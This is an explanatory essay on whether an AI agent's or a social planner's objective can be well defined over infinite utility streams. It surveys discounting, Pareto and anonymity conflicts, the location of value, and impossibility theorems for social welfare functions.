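# Can an AI agent's objective be well defined over infinite outcome streams?

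## What would it mean for an objective over infinite outcomes to be well defined?

An objective, in decision theory and in the study of artificial agents, is a standard by which some outcomes count as better than others. The usual objective is a sum. An economist adds up the well-being of each generation, and a utilitarian adds up the happiness of each person. In reinforcement learning, a machine gets a numerical reward at each step and learns to increase the total. According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected value of such a sum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) quotes this hypothesis and then goes beyond it.

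If an outcome has finitely many parts, the sum of their values is well defined. If it has infinitely many, as with a process that never stops, a future without end, or a universe with infinitely many inhabitants, the sum may not be a number, and keeping the objective then requires replacing the sum with something else. Economists study this problem as intergenerational equity, and philosophers study it as infinite ethics. Both groups repeatedly find a conflict between two principles that seem reasonable. The first is that helping some and harming nobody is an improvement, and the second is that it makes no difference who gets the benefit, or when.

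### How the sum fails

A *stream* is an infinite sequence of utility levels, one for each time step, generation or person. The *utility levels* are the values that a single entry may take, a set that Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, call Y. If Y contains only 0 and 1, then (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) is a stream and (2, 0, 0, 0, ...) is not. Five streams are enough to expose most of the difficulties:

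- A = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...)
- B = (0, 1, 1, 1, ...)
- C = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- D = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- E = (2, 2, 2, 2, ...)

The running total of A goes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that of E goes 2, 4, 6 and so on, both growing without bound. The standard theory of sums has only one positive infinity, so both streams get the same total, although E is better at all times, as Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite*. B, C and D also have infinite totals, so an agent that cared only about the sum would be indifferent among all five. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, retells the logician Krister Segerberg's example of a firm that lasts for ever. One policy earns the firm 1 a year, another earns it 1,000,000 a year, and a board that maximises total profit has no reason to prefer the second. Streams with negative entries may have no sum at all, not even an infinite one.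 For example, the running total of (1, -2, 3, -4, ...) goes 1, -1, 2, -2 and so on, so the standard theory gives it no sum.

The ranking of outcomes also depends on what the entries in a stream stand for, which could be times, places or persons. Philosophers call this the *location of value*. Askell gives a case in which changing the location reverses the ranking of two plans. Under the first plan, every generation consists of three people with utility 1 each, for a total of 3. Under the second, exactly the same people live, but one per generation and with utility 2 each. The first plan has the higher total in every generation, but every person is better off under the second.

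### Why not count later entries for less?

The standard fix is discounting, which multiplies each entry by a weight, with the weights shrinking fast enough to keep the total finite. The usual objective in reinforcement learning has this form. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, A gets the value 1 and E gets 2, as one would hope.

The case against this repair is older than the problem's modern form. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, assuming that the community goes on for ever. He refused to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to "weakness of the imagination". He gave no further argument, but an obvious one is that a year of happiness is no worse for the person who has it just because it falls in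 a later century. At a discount rate that halves the value of an enjoyment every hundred years, somebody born four centuries from now counts for a sixteenth as much as somebody born today. Ramsey ruled out only a lower weight for lateness itself, so one may still multiply a later benefit by the chance that anybody will be there to enjoy it.

He also saw that his sum would diverge, so he used a different total. He defined Bliss as the highest rate of enjoyment that the community can reach or approach, and added up the amounts by which actual enjoyment falls short of it. That total can be finite, so the community can minimise it. If Bliss is 2, then (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...) falls short by a total of 3 and (0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...) by 4, so the first stream is better. The method works only for streams that reach Bliss or approach it quickly enough. A, B, C and D all fall short of it by an infinite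 amount, so the method cannot distinguish between them.

Impartiality over time also requires a lot of saving. Ramsey's rule is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the amount by which current utility falls short of Bliss. In his example, a family with £500 a year should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss at 8. One more pound of spending would add about a sixtieth of a unit, and multiplying that by the £300 saved gives about 5. Ramsey conceded that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

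### Where infinite outcomes come from

The simplest source of infinite outcome streams is an agent that runs without a fixed end. If no step is marked as the last, an objective that adds up rewards ranges over infinite streams, even if the designer doesn't expect the agent to run forever.

Beliefs about the future are another source of infinities. If an agent gives even a small probability to an endless future worth 1 a year, the expected total is infinite, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinity. Ord shows that the expected total can be infinite even when the future is certain to be finite, depending on how the yearly risk of extinction changes over time. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n+1), which equals 1/(n+1). This chance approaches zero as n grows, so extinction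 is certain to come eventually. But the expected number of years survived is the sum of these chances, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without bound.

Even if the yearly risk of extinction is constant, the expected wait for extinction can be infinite when the size of the risk is uncertain. Suppose we know only that the risk lies between 0 and 1 per cent, with every value equally likely. At a constant risk r, the expected wait is 1/r years. The upper half of the range, from 0.5 to 1 per cent, adds about 69 years to the overall expectation. The band from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent is half as likely, but its waits are twice as long, so it also adds about 69 years. Halving the range again and again gives infinitely many bands that each add the same amount, so the overall expectation is infinite.

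Space is the remaining source. Ord cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 work on infinite ethics here, and Askell explains the cosmology in more detail. In the standard model, a universe with zero or negative curvature is infinite unless it has an unusual topology, and satellite measurements strongly suggest that the observable part of ours has zero curvature. If any large enough region has some fixed chance of containing living beings, an infinite universe contains infinitely many of them. Askell finds the evidence from inflationary cosmology, the theory that the universe expanded very rapidly just after the Big Bang, more compelling. In many versions of the theory, the expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions, infinitely many of them fit for life. None of this is settled, and Askell claims only that infinitely many beings are a real possibility.

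Physics may yet rule out these possibilities. If the universe runs down to a state in which nothing can act or feel, every stream has only finitely many nonzero entries. Nobody can influence regions that no signal can reach. On one common view, an infinite quantity is only shorthand for a limit of finite ones and has no meaning until somebody specifies the limit.

Even a small credence in infinite value brings the problem back. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that value is finite still gives infinite value a one-in-a-thousand chance, which makes the expected total infinite whatever the finite possibilities are. Askell finds that many of the puzzles affect decisions even when the credence in infinitely many beings is extremely low. Avoiding the problem requires either a credence of exactly zero, which nothing in current cosmology supports, or a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Ord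 objects to a ceiling because it changes how one must rank ordinary finite outcomes.

The point about limited influence is stronger. An agent that could change only finitely many entries could add up its changes and ignore the rest of the stream. Askell replies that, if inflation is eternal, the part of the universe that present actions can affect may contain infinitely many beings.

Specifying a limit does produce answers, but it adds something to the objective. If we discount C and D at the same rate and let that rate shrink towards zero, C comes out ahead by exactly 1/2. This lead depends entirely on the order of the entries, so someone who thinks order should not matter has been given no reason to accept the result.

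### What the objective has to respect

It is easy to make an objective well defined if it doesn't have to meet any other requirements. A rule that assigns the number 7 to every stream is well defined but useless. The difficulty comes from also requiring the objective to respect benefits and be impartial, and each of these requirements has stronger and weaker forms.

| Demand | What it requires | On the example streams |
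|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | If no entry is lower and at least one is higher, the stream is better. | A is better than B. E is better than the other four. |
| Weak Pareto | If every entry is higher, the stream is better. | E is better than A. There is no verdict on A and B, which agree from the second entry on. |
| Finite anonymity | Rearranging finitely many entries leaves a stream exactly as good. | B is exactly as good as (1, 0, 1, 1, ...). There is no verdict on C and D, which differ everywhere. |
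| Full anonymity | Any rearrangement, even of infinitely many entries, leaves a stream exactly as good. | Swap the first entry of C with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The result is D, so C and D are equally good. |
| Permutation invariance | Rearranging two streams in the same way never changes how they compare with each other. | The same swaps turn C into D and D into C, so neither can be better than the other. |

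Permutation invariance is weaker than full anonymity because it stops C from being better than D but leaves open whether the two are equal or incomparable. Economists mostly work with finite anonymity because full anonymity and strong Pareto are incompatible (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026, *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*).

### Five things "well defined" can mean

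In their survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) distinguish rankings from numerical welfare functions, and the existence of either from the possibility of constructing it. An agent that has to act also needs a way to compare gambles and a best course of action. An objective can have some of these five features without the others.

A *social welfare function* assigns every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. One example is the discounted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which gives A the value 1, B 1/2, C 2/3, D 1/3 and E 2. It breaks finite anonymity because swapping B's first two entries, which gives (1, 0, 1, 1, ...), raises the value from 1/2 to 3/4.

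A **complete ranking** is a transitive ordering that compares every pair of streams. (Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.) Every social welfare function yields a complete ranking, but some complete rankings come from no such function. For example, one rule ranks two streams by the first entry where they differ, preferring the stream with the higher entry. This rule compares every pair and satisfies strong Pareto, but no social welfare function can represent it if the entries can be any real numbers. For each real number r, the rule ranks (r, 1, 0, 0, ...) above (r, 0, 0, 0, ...), so a welfare function would have to leave a gap between their values, and the gaps for different r could not overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

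A *partial ranking* is a transitive ordering that leaves some pairs incomparable. If x is at least as good as y only when no entry of x is lower than the matching entry of y, then E beats A and A beats B, but C and D are incomparable because each is ahead at alternate places. Being incomparable is different from being equal. If C and D were equal, then under strong Pareto raising the first entry of C to 2 would make it better than D, but under this partial ranking the improved C is still incomparable with D. Askell concludes from principles much like those in the table that most infinite worlds are incomparable in this way.

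**A rule that somebody can state.** Every partial ranking can be proved to extend to a complete one, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections at once even where no rule determines them. An object is *non-constructive* if its existence can be proved only with that axiom, so that no explicit rule for it can be stated. Complete rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity are non-constructive. One can rank C against D by decree, and then a few more pairs, but nobody can write down a rule that ranks them all. Fatalini and Serafin quote the economist Susumu Cato on a similar construction, which exists, "but it is invisible to us". Existence is enough for some economists, but a programmer needs a rule that can be written into a program. Even a rule that can be stated may be unusable. "Prefer the stream with the higher long-run average" is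 easy to state, but no finite stretch of observation determines that average.

**A comparison of uncertain prospects.** An agent usually chooses between gambles over streams, and a ranking of streams may not determine a ranking of gambles. Suppose that E is better than A, and A is better than a stream of zeros. This ranking doesn't settle whether A for certain is better than a coin toss between E and the zeros. If the three streams score 2, 1 and 0, the toss has an expected score of 1, which ties with A. If they score 4, 1 and 0, the toss has an expected score of 2 and beats A. Both sets of scores rank the streams the same way, so the objective has to specify how much better one stream is than another as well as which is better. The plain sum also can't rank E for certain above a one-in-a-million chance of E, because it gives both an infinite expected value.

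**A best policy.** A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does after every possible history. An objective can assign a finite number to every stream by an explicit rule and still leave no policy that is best. Suppose an agent can wait or stop at each step. It gets a single reward of n/(n+1) if it stops at step n, and 0 if it never stops. Stopping at step 9 yields 0.9, and stopping at step 99 yields 0.99. The agent always does better by stopping one step later, but it does worst if it never stops.

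This objective is not *continuous*. Under a continuous objective, the utilities of two streams are as close as we like if the streams agree for long enough from the start. Waiting a million steps and then stopping produces the same first million entries as never stopping, but its utility is almost 1, while the utility of never stopping is 0. The discounted sum is continuous if the entries are bounded. With entries between 0 and 1 and the weights above, two streams that agree in their first ten places differ in value by at most 1/1024. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists when the utility function is continuous and the agent chooses among finitely many actions. They exclude preferences about what happens only in the infinite tail of a history, because an optimal policy for those preferences is often undefined.

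## Why do Pareto and impartiality conflict once outcomes are infinite?

With finitely many people, Pareto and impartiality never conflict, and together they settle more cases than either does alone. Suppose three people have utilities (2, 7, 5) under one policy and (6, 2, 4) under another. The first person does better under the second policy and the other two do better under the first, so strong Pareto gives no verdict. But impartiality means it doesn't matter who gets which utility, so we can rearrange (2, 7, 5) as (7, 2, 5). This is at least as high as (6, 2, 4) in every place and higher in two, so the first policy is better by strong Pareto.

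The general form of this test is *Suppes-Sen dominance*: one list is at least as good as another if some rearrangement of it is at least as high in every place. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, trace the idea to the philosopher Patrick Suppes in 1966 and note that the economist Amartya Sen and others later extended it. The easy way to apply the test is to sort both lists from highest to lowest and compare them place by place. It leaves many pairs unranked, such as (5, 1) and (3, 2), where the first list is higher in the first place and lower in the second. A utilitarian prefers (5, 1) for its larger total, and someone who gives priority to the worst off prefers (3, 2). Both still accept the dominance test, because it follows from strong Pareto, anonymity and transitivity.

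Pareto and impartiality conflict because an infinite stream can be a Pareto improvement on a rearrangement of itself. This can't happen with a finite list, because rearranging the list leaves its total unchanged, while helping somebody and harming nobody raises the total.

### The proof

The streams C = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and F = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differ only in their first entry, so strong Pareto makes C better.

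C can be rearranged into F. Every 1 moves two places to the right, so the ones end up in places 3, 5, 7 and so on. The 0 in place 2 moves to place 1, and every later 0 moves two places to the left, so the zeros end up in places 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Each entry of C goes to exactly one place, and each place receives exactly one entry. Full anonymity therefore makes C and F equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto.

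Luc Van Liedekerke published an argument of this kind in 1995, which Askell sets out with C and the stream (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The argument needs only two utility levels and doesn't add utilities up, and the ranking need not compare every pair of outcomes. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) makes clear that the ranking need not even be an order. Suppose a world gives 1 to every member of an infinite group and 0 to everyone else, with infinitely many people outside the group. For any such group, some rearrangement gives 1 to only part of the group and 0 to everyone else. Some members have lost and nobody has gained, yet full anonymity counts the two worlds as equally good.

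Replacing Pareto with weak Pareto avoids the conflict only in some cases. Askell adapts an example from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero in which there is one person for each integer, with utility equal to that integer. If everyone's utility rises by 1, everybody is better off, so even weak Pareto counts the change as an improvement. But the new world contains exactly the same utility levels as the old one, once each, so full anonymity treats the two worlds as equally good. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, therefore describe the conflict as one between weak Pareto and full anonymity.

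This version works only if the old world has no lowest utility level. If it had one, the rearranged world would have the same lowest level, and anyone at that level would have had to rise from a lower one, which is impossible. So weak Pareto and full anonymity are compatible if the only utility levels are 0 and 1.

### Which rearrangements are safe?

In the rearrangement that turns C into F, the 1 in the first place moves to the third, the 1 in the third moves to the fifth, and so on without end. The first place loses its 1, and every other place ends up with the value it had before. The proof doesn't apply to finite anonymity, which covers only rearrangements that move finitely many entries. In those, each chain of moves must return to its starting place, so the total over the moved entries stays the same. Any gain in one place therefore comes with a loss in another, and neither stream is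 a Pareto improvement on the other.

But finite anonymity is a fairly weak kind of impartiality. Askell discusses an artificial rule, due to Luc Lauwers, that values a stream at the limit of its even-numbered entries. This rule gives both (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (5, 1, 5, 1, ...) the value 1. It ignores half of all generations, yet it satisfies finite anonymity because rearranging finitely many entries never changes a limit.

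Mitra and Basu (2007), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams*, found exactly how much impartiality is compatible with strong Pareto, a result that Demichelis and colleagues restate. If a transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto, every rearrangement that never makes a difference to it must be *cyclic*, which means that it consists entirely of loops of finite length, though there may be infinitely many loops. Together, these rearrangements must also form a *group*, so that carrying out two of them in turn, or undoing one, gives another rearrangement in the collection. Conversely, any group of cyclic rearrangements is compatible with strong Pareto. Applying Suppes-Sen dominance using only the rearrangements in that group gives a suitable ranking.

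Indifference to moving entries along an endless line conflicts with strong Pareto. If there are 1s along the line from some place onwards and 0s everywhere else, moving every entry one step along turns one 1 into a 0 and changes nothing else. The group condition comes from transitivity, since a ranking that is indifferent to each of two rearrangements must also be indifferent to doing one after the other. For example, swapping the entries of C within successive pairs gives D = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and swapping the second entry of D with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on gives F. Each step is compatible with strong Pareto because none of its loops involves more than two places. But a ranking that is indifferent to both steps must treat C and F as equally good, while strong Pareto ranks C higher because F is C with its first 1 changed to 0. An impartial person who accepts strong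 Pareto must therefore choose between two sets of swaps that seem equally acceptable, so there is no largest class of safe rearrangements.

The usual choice is the class of *fixed-step* rearrangements, which cut the stream into blocks of equal length and move entries only within their blocks. This class includes the first set of swaps but excludes the second, because some of those swaps cross a block boundary however long the blocks are. Requiring impartiality under fixed-step rearrangements also rules out Lauwers's artificial rule, since swapping the entries in each pair of (5, 1, 5, 1, ...) changes its value from 1 to 5.

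Unfortunately, the choice depends on where the first block begins. Suppose that C and D are equally good, and add a generation with utility 0 to the start of each. One would expect the new streams to be equally good too, a condition economists call stationarity. But the new streams are D and F, so C would again be as good as F. Demichelis and colleagues prove that a ranking can satisfy stationarity and strong Pareto while being unaffected by some rearrangements that move infinitely many generations. In the large family of cases they construct, however, each of those rearrangements also leaves infinitely many generations in place.

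One can also relax transitivity. Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2010) show that if only "better than" has to be transitive, all cyclic rearrangements can count at once as leaving a stream equally good. Then C is as good as D, D is as good as F, and C is still better than F. This restores symmetry between the two sets of swaps, but "equally good" no longer means that one stream can replace the other in further comparisons.

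### Times, places or persons?

The proof works whatever the entries stand for, so no choice of location removes the conflict. But the choice determines what counts as an improvement under strong Pareto, and the philosopher James Cain showed in 1995 that this can matter a great deal.

In one thought experiment, infinitely many immortal people are spread through an infinite universe. Each stays in one place, and any finite volume contains only finitely many of them. One act creates a sphere of suffering that starts a foot across and widens by a foot a year. Everyone inside it suffers at a fixed level, and everyone outside is happy at a fixed level. The alternative act creates a sphere of happiness that grows in the same way, and everyone outside it suffers.

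At any given time, the sphere of suffering contains only finitely many people, and infinitely many are happy outside it, so the first act is better if we compare the outcomes at each time. But it is worse for every person. Somebody 1,000 feet from the centre is happy for about 2,000 years and then suffers forever, and the same happens to everyone else, sooner or later depending on their distance.

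Cain's people live forever, but the conflict doesn't require this. In an example of Askell's, there are infinitely many islands with four people on each, all living for the same fifty years. In a world called Balmy, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable. In another called Blustery, one is happy and three are miserable. The same people exist in both worlds, though many of them live on different islands. They fall into three infinite groups:

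| Group | In Balmy | In Blustery |
|---|---|---|
| X | happy | happy |
| Y | miserable | happy |
| Z | miserable | miserable |

Balmy is better when compared island by island, but Blustery is better when compared person by person, since the people in Y gain and nobody loses. Both can be true because the same infinite group of people can live three to an island or one to an island.

Askell thinks this settles the matter in favour of persons. Ethics is about how well people's lives go, and how happiness is distributed across space matters only through its effect on people. If the people in Y asked why they should be miserable, the answer would be that the happy people will live closer together, which benefits none of them.

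The opposing case starts from how few outcomes can be ranked when persons are the locations. Vallentyne and Kagan's 1997 proposal for ranking infinite worlds leaves the type of location open, and Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, argues for positions in space and time. Suppose that infinitely many people stand in a line, and an agent must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Letting every second person die seems clearly worse. Strong Pareto alone doesn't rank the two outcomes, because some people, such as the fifth, survive in the first case and die in the second. But the outcomes must be incomparable if strong Pareto applies to persons, it makes no difference who in particular the people are, and the same people could have stood elsewhere in the line. Positions, unlike people, can't change places, so a theory based on positions can rank the first case as worse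 because deaths are denser along the line.

Askell accepts the incomparability. Wilkinson thinks it disqualifies a moral theory, because a theory may have gaps in exotic cases but must give verdicts in decisions that agents actually face. Wilkinson also thinks that any choice about which infinite set of future people to benefit resembles the line.

Wilkinson also explains how to match locations across two outcomes. An agent can't change the past, so the outcomes of any two available acts share a history. One can identify the same future position in both outcomes by its distances from four events in that history. This method assumes a simpler geometry than that of relativistic spacetime. People are harder to match because different acts may lead to different people being born, in which case strong Pareto over persons doesn't apply.

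Another of Wilkinson's examples shows most clearly the drawback of comparing outcomes by position. An infinite line of people can perform either of two dances. In one, the values along the line are (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and in the other they are (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...). The dancers stand in a different order in each dance, so each dancer gets the same value either way. Strong Pareto over positions still ranks the first dance as better, although it is better for nobody. Wilkinson admits that this objection is appealing but thinks that widespread incomparability is worse.

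This trade-off seems to be the crux. The dance and island examples are good evidence that positions don't matter in themselves. Wilkinson's argument shows what a theory loses by ignoring positions, but it doesn't explain why they should matter. Someone who needs a verdict on the line of people may have reason to use positions, but this is a weaker claim than saying that happiness is worse when spread more thinly.

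Askell argues that we can strictly rank almost no infinite worlds if we try to avoid the dispute by treating individual experiences as the locations and ignoring who has them and where. Such a view can also fail to count a change as an improvement even when it makes every person in an infinite world better off.

### What to give up

Keeping full anonymity and weakening Pareto means giving up far more than the verdict on C and F. If the only utility levels are 0 and 1, any two streams with infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros are rearrangements of each other, so all such streams tie. If 1 stands for living and 0 for dying, letting every second person die would be no worse than letting every fifth person die. Rescuing a billion people would also be no improvement if infinitely many others lived and infinitely many died.

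Hamkins and Montero nevertheless reject even weak Pareto, using the example of an infinite soccer team. The team has a player for every integer, and the number on each shirt gives the player's talent. Training then raises everyone's talent by 1. The players don't need new shirts, because each can take the shirt of the player one level above. Hamkins and Montero argue that the team would have needed new shirts if it had really improved. Askell replies that every player is better than before, and that anybody who cared about being talented would rather be on the team after the training. The example shows that the same set of talent levels can describe a team before and after everyone improves, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether that set is all that matters.

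Van Liedekerke and Lauwers propose a milder weakening of Pareto, under which a gain is certain to count only if it goes to a group of positive measure. Every finite group in an infinite population has measure zero. This lets them be indifferent to rearrangements like the one from C to F, in which no entry moves more than two places. They argue that strong Pareto is too demanding because it requires us to take account of every individual in an infinite population. But a finite group may be very large and its gains enormous, and Askell sees no reason to be indifferent to them. The weakened principle would give no guidance to an agent that can affect only finitely many people.

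Weakening impartiality looks better, partly because full anonymity may never have been a good statement of it. Impartiality requires indifference between benefiting one group and benefiting another *equally large* group by the same amounts. Full anonymity also assumes that two infinite groups are equally large whenever their members can be paired off. Wilkinson points out that infinite sets can be compared in other ways. For example, the places that have a 1 in C include all the places that have a 1 in F, plus one more. By that standard, C has more beneficiaries, so preferring it involves no favouritism.

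Goodman and Lederman reach a similar conclusion by considering the bare Pareto test, which ranks one world above another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. The test violates full anonymity, but it gives no individual special treatment and satisfies permutation invariance. If we apply the rearrangement from C to F to both streams, C becomes F, and F becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Strong Pareto ranks C above F and F above the new stream, so the order of the pair stays the same and no contradiction arises.

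But permutation invariance isn't sufficient for impartiality. The bare Pareto test is permutation invariant, yet it can't compare giving 1 to a million people with giving 1 to a single different person. The remedy is to require that any two worlds be comparable if they differ for only finitely many people. Together with permutation invariance, this implies finite anonymity. Suppose two worlds differ only in that one gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and the other does the reverse. Swapping Ann and Bob turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. Since the worlds must be comparable, they are equally good.

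Anyone who accepts this has to deny that a rearranged world always has the same value, even when the two worlds can't be told apart without knowing who the people are. Askell describes a duplicate of Balmy that also has three happy people and one miserable person on every island. In the duplicate, the people in X and Y are happy and only those in Z are miserable. The duplicate is better by strong Pareto, because the people in Y gain and nobody loses.

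This can seem absurd, as though names mattered. Askell answers that people's identities matter only when we compare two worlds, because we need to know who in one world is the same person as somebody in the other. If we replaced everyone in both worlds but kept these correspondences, the ranking would stay the same. So we can't always determine how good a world is by examining it alone. This seems a smaller loss than indifference to a billion rescues, but Askell also proves that strong Pareto and permutation invariance together rule out any complete ranking.

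## Can a number, or any rule that can be written down, rank every stream?

No complete ranking can satisfy both permutation invariance and strong Pareto, so anyone who wants to compare every pair of streams has to settle for finite anonymity, a weaker form of impartiality that is compatible with strong Pareto. Ideally, a social welfare function would satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, because an agent could then look for the available stream with the highest number. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* that the usual methods of constrained maximisation don't apply without such a function.

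### Two impossibility theorems

In *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2021), Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti trace this line of research to a 1965 theorem by the economist Peter Diamond. Diamond allowed every number from 0 to 1 as a utility level and proved that no complete ranking of the resulting streams satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity together.

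Diamond's version of continuity measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap between matching entries, whereas the version introduced earlier counts two streams as close if they agree for long enough from the start. The streams (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, ...) differ everywhere but are only 0.01 apart, while A and B differ in one place and are 1 apart. A ranking is continuous in Diamond's sense if a strict preference between two streams survives any change that is small enough in every entry at once.

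The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson observed in 1980 that continuity "reflects a value judgment". Strong Pareto makes (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) better than a stream of zeros. Continuity then requires (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) to be better than (e, e, e, e, ...) for some small positive number e. A utilitarian would prefer (e, e, e, e, ...) however small e is, because its total is infinite. So one might respond to Diamond's theorem by dropping continuity.

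Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that no social welfare function, continuous or not, can assign a number to every stream while satisfying both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if the only utility levels are 0 and 1.

To prove it, suppose that there is such a function, W. List the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, so that each place in a stream has its own fraction. For every real number r between 0 and 1, build two streams:

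- x(r) has a 1 in every place whose fraction is below r, and a 0 everywhere else.
- z(r) is the same as x(r) except for one more 1, in the first place where x(r) has a 0.

The first nine places look like this for a few values of r:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
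| z(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.55) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By strong Pareto, z(r) is better than x(r), so there is a gap on the number line between W(x(r)) and W(z(r)). The next step is to show that the gaps for different values of r never overlap.

If s is greater than r, then x(s) has a 1 everywhere x(r) does, and infinitely many others, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The stream z(r) has the same 1s as x(r) plus one more. If x(s) also has a 1 in that extra place, then x(s) is better than z(r) by strong Pareto. This happens when r = 0.3 and s = 0.55.

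With r = 0.3 and s = 0.45, the extra 1 in z(r) is in the first place, where x(s) has a 0. In a case like this, we can swap the extra 1 with a 0 from a place whose fraction lies between r and s. Here, swapping the first two entries of z(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...). By finite anonymity, the swap doesn't change the stream's value. Every 1 in the new stream is matched by a 1 in x(0.45), so x(0.45) is again better by strong Pareto.

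Either way, W(x(s)) is higher than W(z(r)), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. This gives a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap would have to contain a different fraction, but there are too few fractions for that. So W can't exist, just as no such function exists for the first-difference rule, which ranks streams by the first entry where they differ.

This proof needs only zeros and ones as utility levels, whereas the example of the first-difference rule used every real number. But it needs a separate stream for every real number r, so it doesn't apply to a collection of streams that can be listed one by one. It is therefore unclear whether the proof applies to a machine with finite memory.

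Diamond's theorem follows from Basu and Mitra's. Suppose that a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and Diamond's continuity, and that utilities can be any number from 0 to 1. For any given stream, the constant stream (c, c, c, ...) is no better when c is 0 and no worse when c is 1. Continuity rules out a jump from worse to better as c increases, so at some c the two streams are equally good. Using this c as the given stream's value yields a social welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, no such function satisfies finite anonymity, so the ranking doesn't either.

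### How much of Pareto can a number keep?

Since finite anonymity is already weak, most later work weakens Pareto until a function can satisfy both axioms. The weaker versions of Pareto all still require that no generation loses, but they differ in how many generations must gain before a stream counts as better.

Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, required an improved stream to rank higher only when infinitely many generations gain, so a benefit to a finite group need not count. The impossibility remains. The proof above still works if z(r) is formed by adding infinitely many ones to x(r) instead of a single one, in places whose fractions decrease towards r. For any s greater than r, all but finitely many of these fractions lie below s, so all but finitely many of the added ones match ones in x(s). Finitely many swaps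 deal with the rest.

One can also require that a sizeable share of generations gain, but in an infinite stream this share may never approach a fixed value. Suppose the generations fall into blocks that end at the factorials (places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on), and only the odd-numbered blocks gain. The share of gainers is 84 per cent of the first 120 generations, 14 per cent of the first 720, and 88 per cent of the first 5,040. As more generations are counted, the share keeps swinging and comes as close as we like to both 100 per cent and zero.

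*Upper asymptotic Pareto* counts the gains as an improvement if the share of gainers is above some positive level infinitely often. *Lower asymptotic Pareto* counts them only if the share eventually stays above some positive level. Dubey and colleagues proved in 2020 that the upper version is still too strong for any Y with at least two levels. Their proof uses the factorial blocks, with a whole block wherever Basu and Mitra's proof has a single entry. Each block is long enough to outweigh everything before it.

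The lower version is the first that a numerical ranking can satisfy. Dubey and colleagues report that Petri proved in 2019 that a function satisfying lower asymptotic Pareto and finite anonymity exists if and only if Y is finite. For a finite Y, one can use the long-run average or, if the average never settles, the lowest value it keeps returning to. This gives A the value 1, and C and D the value 1/2. If nobody loses and the share of gainers stays above a tenth, the average rises by at least a tenth of the smallest step between levels in Y. With infinitely many levels there may be no smallest step, so the gains can shrink towards zero and leave the average unchanged. Even with a finite Y, B gets the same value as A, because one generation's loss doesn't change the long-run average.

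Petri's impossibility proof uses groups of gainers whose share stays below 100 per cent, so it might not have applied to a slightly weaker axiom. In 2021, Dubey and colleagues considered such an axiom, *density-one Pareto*, which requires one stream to be ranked above another only if the share of gainers approaches 100 per cent. They showed that Y still has to be finite.

Weak Pareto requires a stream to rank higher if every generation gains. Under this condition, a function can work for some infinite sets Y of possible levels. Basu and Mitra reportedly proved this in 2007 for Y = {1, 2, 3, ...}, using the lowest entry in a stream as its value, since the lowest entry must rise if every generation gains. But they also showed that no function works if Y includes all the numbers from 0 to 1.

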